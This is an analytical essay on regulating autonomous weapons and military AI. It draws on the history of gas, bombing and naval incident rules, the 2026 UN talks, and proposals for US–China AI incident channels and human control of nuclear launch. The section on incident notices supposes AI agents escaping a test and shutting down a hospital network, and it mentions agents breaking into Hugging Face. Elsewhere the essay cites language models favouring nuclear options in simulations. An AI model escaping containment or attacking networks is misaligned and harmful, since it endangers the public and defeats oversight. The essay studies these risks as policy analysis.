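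### Simple bans and reciprocity

Lamberth and Scharre conclude from cases like this that complete bans hold better than conditional rules, and that reciprocity (fear of retaliation in kind) matters more than a rule's legal form.

The history of poison gas supports both lessons. Before 1914 the leading powers had banned only projectiles that spread gas, so when Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, it could claim to have followed the rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas altogether. The main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they had large stocks and were bombing each other's cities.

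Fear of retaliation explains the limited use of gas in the Second World War better than the Geneva Protocol does. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Italy had ratified it but still used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, against an army that could not respond in kind. The United States did not use gas in the Second World War, although it did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Gas was also less useful than bombing, so its record does not isolate how much the simplicity of the ban helped.

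States abandoned a rule on submarine warfare because obeying it made the weapon useless. Maritime law required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew to safety before sinking its ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The United States had accepted the same rule by treaty, but its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

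The 1997 land mine ban no longer fits the first lesson as well as it did. Its central rule is very simple, and Lamberth and Scharre counted it as a success in 2023. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. Even a simple ban may therefore fail when the likely enemy has not accepted it.

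### The 1977 protocol and later practice

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 said little about bombing. Governments added rules on it in 1977 with Additional Protocol I, which now has more than 170 members. The protocol prohibits attacks on civilians. It requires commanders to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. One clause forbids bombing several separate military targets in a city as if they were a single target, which would have outlawed most of the area bombing of the Second World War.

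The protocol also bans reprisals against civilians, which had caused accidents to escalate. But when Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians. The United States, India and Israel have never ratified the protocol, although the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Western air forces changed how they chose targets. In February 1991 an American strike on a Baghdad bunker killed hundreds of civilians sheltering there, and commanders then sharply restricted attacks on the city. During NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, military lawyers reviewed targets and allied governments vetoed some of them. The bombing lasted 78 days and killed about 500 civilians by independent estimates. Neither Iraq nor Yugoslavia was obeying the laws of war, so fear that they would stop cannot explain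 this caution. Lamberth and Scharre allow for such cases, noting that domestic institutions can keep a democracy complying after its enemy stops.

Law was only one cause of the change. In December 1972, before the protocol existed, American bombers dropped more than 15,000 tons of bombs around Hanoi and Haiphong and killed about 1,600 civilians. That is roughly one death for every ten tons, compared with nearly one per ton in Britain during the Second World War, though many people had already left Hanoi. Guided bombs later made it easier to obey the rules and still destroy the target, whereas a British crew in 1940 that bombed only targets it could identify would have brought most of its bombs home.

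Those who think rules on the use of weapons break down in a major war can point out that NATO and the United States were fighting much weaker opponents. Russia is a party to the 1977 protocol but has repeatedly struck Ukrainian cities and power stations since 2022. The attacks on the power grid have continued even though the International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over them.

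The evidence suggests that the law changes practice when a state can obey it and still expect to win. There is little sign that it restrains a government that thinks it may lose the war by obeying. Lamberth and Scharre similarly argue that bombers and submarines might have been easier to control if the balance between attack and defence had developed differently. For autonomous weapons, much will depend on how far human control reduces their effectiveness in combat. The reduction is small when an operator has a reliable connection to a drone. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts that connection, requiring a human decision at the last moment may mean losing the drone without hitting the target.

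### Proposed rules for autonomous weapons

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Existing law on protecting civilians applies to these weapons, but those who want new rules argue that it is hard to obey when nobody can predict or limit a weapon's effects.

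The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has a similar position. The United States has preferred a more flexible standard, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The table's judgements are inferences from the history of bombing.

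| Proposed rule | Simple or conditional | How a force could break it by accident | What the enemy would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | Simple | A drone sent to destroy vehicles attacks a group of people | Deaths caused by a drone that may have had a pilot |
| No unpredictable autonomous weapons | Conditional, because predictability is a matter of degree | A weapon passes its tests, then behaves differently in snow or smoke | A strange attack that could be deliberate |
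| Human review of every target that AI identifies | Fairly simple | The connection fails after approval and the weapon picks something else | An attack on the wrong target |
| Appropriate human judgement | Conditional | Officers approve targets faster and faster until the review means little | Probably nothing |

The ban on targeting people has the clearest wording. It would still allow the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles and weapons that home in on radar, both of which armed forces have used for decades. The ban is less clear about weapons that target vehicles, because vehicles usually have people in them. The mine ban treaty similarly permits mines designed for vehicles, and its members have argued for years about fuses so sensitive that a person could set them off.

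Accidents matter more than they did in 1940 because autonomous weapons can be used in such large numbers. If an army launched 1,000 autonomous drones a day against vehicles, and one in 2,000 attacked a person on foot by mistake, the army would break the ban about every other day without anyone deciding to. The enemy would soon stop complying if it treated each case as deliberate, but if it excused every case, it would excuse deliberate ones too.

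Breaches of a standard of appropriate judgement would rarely be so visible. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, the Pentagon struck over 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. This pace shows how little time a review might take in a large campaign, though it is not evidence of carelessness, because planners had probably chosen many of the targets beforehand and several teams can work at once. Since nobody has said how much judgement is appropriate, a commander under pressure could shorten the review repeatedly without ever clearly breaking the rule.

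Reciprocity is harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to gas. Soldiers knew when the enemy had used chlorine, but people attacked by a drone often cannot tell whether software or a pilot selected the target. A state could therefore suspect violations that never happened, or miss real ones. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating behaviour that other states can observe, as the limits on bombing cities did, but warn that a software update could change the behaviour quickly. If a rule kept autonomous weapons out of towns, violations would at least leave visible evidence. But armies seldom stay out of towns, and the rule would depend on them doing so.

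### The negotiations in Geneva and New York

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. The December 2021 review conference ended without agreement on treaty negotiations. According to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*, sources following the talks told Reuters that Russia, India and the United States were among those opposing a new treaty.

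A group of government experts then spent three years working on possible elements of an agreement. In early September 2026 they adopted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, with the support of nearly 130 countries, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it says Russia, the United States and others weakened the final version, which no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability or reliability.

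Removing design and development from the text brings it closer to the old rules for bombing, since governments could build any weapons they liked and would accept limits only on using them. The experts also narrowed the text's scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict, so it applies less to policing or border control.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch based on Washington Post reporting, describes the last day of UN negotiations on AI weapons. In a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers on each side, changed the text so quickly that smaller delegations could not keep up. Among other things, they removed a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack, one of the few provisions with a fairly clear test of compliance. The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some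 of those removed, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered it updated within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September.

In October 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations, and nine abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The United States had supported the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. It was also one of five countries to oppose a broader resolution on military AI in December 2025, which 167 countries supported, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

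The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and so prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. The main positions were as follows:

- **States seeking a treaty.** Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.
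- **United States.** It proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.
- **Russia.** It led the opposition to a mandate for a treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was obstructing the talks deliberately, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept.
- **China.** It abstained in New York but, according to Antena 3, was open to a new protocol in Geneva. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.
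- **India.** It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023, arguing that the subject belonged in Geneva. It was not among the five countries that voted against the resolution in October 2026.

The positions of Britain, France and Germany are less clear. Antena 3 lists them among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

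On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Unlike in 2021, the conference agreed to produce something, but Russia and the United States can still block whatever the group writes.

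The delay could make a ban harder to agree on. Lamberth and Scharre think states may give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces rely on it. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to choose their own targets have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely. Such drones may be widespread by 2028.

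Some observers want willing states to negotiate in a separate forum that does not require consensus, as they did over land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. These states could then write a short, strict ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the mine ban and might stay out of this one too. The mine ban may have had some influence on the United States, which hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991 but supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Like the mine ban, a ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would be weakest among members that expect to fight a country outside it.

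## Hotlines, incident notices and human control of nuclear launch

Rivals that cannot agree to limit a weapon may still agree on ways to keep an accident from starting a war. When German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain responded as if the attack had been deliberate. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted confidence-building measures intended to prevent such misreadings by making each side's actions easier to understand, without limiting either arsenal.

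### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. Two days later, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. He made the announcement on Moscow radio partly because his usual channels were slow.

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. Each government wrote in its own language, and operators exchanged test messages every hour.

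The hotline was first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to explain the flight to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, because Soviet ships in the area could have seen the aircraft without knowing their purpose. There is no proof that Moscow would otherwise have misread the flight, but the hotline existed to prevent that kind of confusion.

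War on the Rocks (2026) notes that Washington used the hotline again during the 1973 war. The United States still put its nuclear forces on higher alert the same month. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which also handle routine notices. On 11 September 2001, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States used them to assure the Kremlin that US defensive measures were not aimed at Russia.

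### The rules at sea

At sea, the danger came from crews who could see each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past the carrier *Essex*. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to follow these rules:

- Ships had to obey the international rules against collisions, stay well clear of the other side's ships and avoid disrupting their formations.
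- Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots had to take particular care near ships that were launching or landing aircraft. They could not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects dangerously close to them.
- Ships used agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and each side normally gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities.
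- Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers met every year to review them.

By the US Navy's count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations could explain the early part of the fall, but not why the number stayed low after relations worsened again. The agreement was less effective against deliberate harassment. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in waters that the Soviet Union claimed, and in 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer.

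### Why an autonomous system is harder to read

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) explains why these rules do not transfer easily to machines. A human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous vessel follows its programming even when its commander would have acted differently. Commanders cannot foresee every encounter, so sending such vessels into a crisis commits them in advance to responses they may regret.

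A gun pointed at a ship is a clear threat because somebody has chosen to point it, but an uncrewed boat may turn towards a destroyer because of an order, a faulty sensor or a badly written patrol route.

Attribution is hardest in computer networks. Unlike a warship, which flies a flag, an AI agent may be a copy of a model that anyone can download. Investigators who find that an attack used a Chinese open-weight model therefore cannot conclude from that alone that China was responsible.

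CNAS proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It also suggests marking autonomous systems so that others can recognise them, and keeping them out of some areas. Another proposal is for armed forces to be more open about how they test AI, since each may cut testing short if it thinks its rivals are doing so. The table applies the 1972 rules to autonomous ships and aircraft, with details inferred from the agreement and these proposals.

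| 1972 rule | Version for autonomous systems | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear | A minimum distance written into both sides' software | Jamming can make a vessel misjudge its position |
| Do not aim weapons or make mock attacks | No aiming at crewed ships without a human order | Outsiders cannot see whether a person gave the order |
| Signal intentions | Lights or radio codes that identify the system and announce turns | Rivals may harass a vessel more freely if they know nobody is aboard |
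| Give notice of dangerous activity | Notice of areas where autonomous systems will operate | The notice shows a rival where to look for them |
| Review incidents every year | Exchange of recordings | Recordings may reveal how the software works |

Uncrewed aircraft are at risk of harassment. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit the drone's propeller. Russian pilots would probably have been more cautious with a crewed aircraft. The United States did not retaliate with force, so uncrewed systems can also make an incident less dangerous.

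### How an AI incident notice could work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and shut down a hospital network in Shanghai. The following sequence combines suggestions from specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* with inferences from the naval agreement.

1. **The company discovers what happened.** A captain knows at once that his ship has hit another. OpenAI needed about a week after its agents broke into Hugging Face to connect the attack with its own models.
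2. **The company tells its government.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries first need domestic rules that require companies to report serious incidents. California's law gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The longer limit is far too slow for a crisis between nuclear powers.
3. **Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.** Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to computers in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's test would produce more notices, while Chan's could delay a warning until the damage was done.
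4. **A duty officer sends the notice.** It should state which system is involved, which networks it has reached, whether it is still running and what the sender is doing to stop it. Technical staff could handle most cases, but Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says the two leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command.
5. **The other government responds.** It compares the notice with its own records, blocks the agents and decides whether to hold back retaliation while it asks questions.
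6. **Specialists review the case later.** They could meet regularly, as the naval officers do.

The victim will often know about an attack before the owner does, so both sides need to be able to use the channel to ask about attacks as well as admit to them. They also need a way to deal with lies, because a government that had ordered an attack could blame its AI. A notice would be more believable if it came with help that an attacker would not want to give, such as the addresses and stolen passwords the agents were using. This help could expose secrets, and Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

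Even a fast notice might come too late. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published before the September summit. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline but warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, so he and Sisson also want limits on what AI may start by itself. Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure.

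### Where AI meets nuclear weapons

AI could affect a nuclear decision when warning systems look for an attack, when officials assess the situation and prepare options, and when someone orders a launch.

Satellites and radars produce more early-warning data than people can examine, so AI could help analyse it. But CNAS points out that machine learning usually needs many examples, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A program trained only to recognise launches would not have treated the small number of missiles as evidence of a false alarm.

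False alarms are a problem even for very good systems because real attacks are so rare. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm that day. When p is very small, the chance that an alarm is real is approximately

p × d / (p × d + f)

In a hypothetical example, the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm each day. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. If AI reduced false alarms tenfold, about 9 per cent would be real. False alarms would come once in roughly 270 years instead of once in 27, so officers might never experience one. They could come to trust the system completely, although ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

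A second, independent system helps far more. If satellites and radars each have the original error rates and both raise an alarm on the same day, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99 per cent. But if the same AI model interprets both sets of data, one mistake may trigger both alarms, so the second alarm adds little evidence. Using one model for both could therefore make an armed force's warning system less reliable overall, even if it makes each sensor more accurate.

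The danger in decision support is that a model presents a false picture or favours aggressive options. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, false AI-generated intelligence almost led Washington and Beijing into war. If that account is accurate, the danger is no longer limited to simulations.

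During the Cold War, the Soviet Union partly automated nuclear launch with a system known as Perimeter. It could detect signs of a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with the high command, then pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, but it still depended on those officers to launch. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* says that no nuclear power has given AI the authority to launch weapons.

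### Promises of human control

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly done so. They did not define human control or provide any way to check it. They also agreed in general terms that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly.

The Biden–Xi wording is narrower than a commitment the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. That commitment covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, so it extended to early warning and intelligence. Under the Biden–Xi wording, an AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. The wording also does not clearly exclude a nuclear-armed drone that a person launches but software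 steers.

| Commitment | Scope | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitment, 2022 | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | China and Russia did not join |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Responsible use of military AI in general | The final text has no clause on nuclear weapons |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Early warning and decision support |
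| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | "Major" military actions, by the American account | No written text |

The United States launched the 2023 declaration, and nearly sixty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promised, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is voluntary, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. The first version, published in February 2023, called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the clause was missing from the version opened for endorsement that November.

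Jiang wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. A leader who has a few minutes to decide and receives all information through AI formally makes the decision, but has little basis for rejecting the system's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, similarly fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machines unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people.

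The narrow promise also has advantages. Governments can explain it in a sentence and have little reason to break it, since few leaders want to hand the launch decision to a machine. A broader rule might keep AI out of early warning even where AI reduced false alarms, and no outsider could confirm compliance. A practical compromise would allow AI in early warning but also require a source of information that does not pass through it. According to Pravda.Ru, experts have also suggested isolating launch systems from networks that run AI and letting data reach commanders only through one-way links.

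Pravda.Ru also relays a South China Morning Post report that the United States, Russia and China were seeking a joint commitment on human control over nuclear weapons at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The three presidents issued a declaration there on 19 November 2026. According to News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026), they declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* also reports a pledge of closer cooperation on AI. None of these accounts reports an agreed commitment on AI in nuclear command, so the South China Morning Post report is evidence only of talks.

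### The American–Chinese dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The American account refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents" and a next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese account uses "AI" and places the exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American version is not limited to hypothetical future systems. Neither account defines what counts as an incident.

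On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

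The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two governments had set the next exchange for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether officials met that day. The newspaper called the September talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the first of their kind, although American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes their agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow an autonomous drone to make a small attack, but the first might not. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued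 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says only that AI should always remain under human control and does not mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding.

### The case for starting with notices

War on the Rocks treats the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. It is moderately optimistic about them, since Washington and Moscow agreed on similar steps while competing intensely. Both governments can want to win a race in AI and still want to avoid an accidental war. Agreed expectations about behaviour can also provide early warning, because others will notice when a state departs from them.

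China has shown some interest in such measures. According to ECFR, it has a missile-launch notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States, though it voluntarily notified Washington before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US militaries met in November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

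But China has also broken off contact when tension was highest. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes that meetings under a 1998 maritime safety agreement stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long objected that safety rules make it less risky for American forces to operate close to China. A reliable way to explain AI accidents could similarly make governments and companies less careful about preventing them.

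War on the Rocks adds that negotiations over such measures can become an end in themselves and that states can easily abandon them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that a European agreement called for. Those who want real limits on AI may fear that an incident channel will let leaders claim progress without accepting such limits.

That objection is strongest if a channel replaces limits that governments would otherwise accept. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relations. If he is right, refusing to start with notices would not make limits more likely.

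Which officials run an agreement may matter as much as its text. Naval officers ran the 1972 agreement, and they had a direct interest in their crews' safety. Economic officials are in charge of the AI dialogue, and United Daily News reports that they are preparing it within the two countries' trade consultations. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its controls on remote access to chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A worse trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. Separate duty officers and regular test messages, like those of the 1963 hotline, would make the incident channel more likely to stay open.
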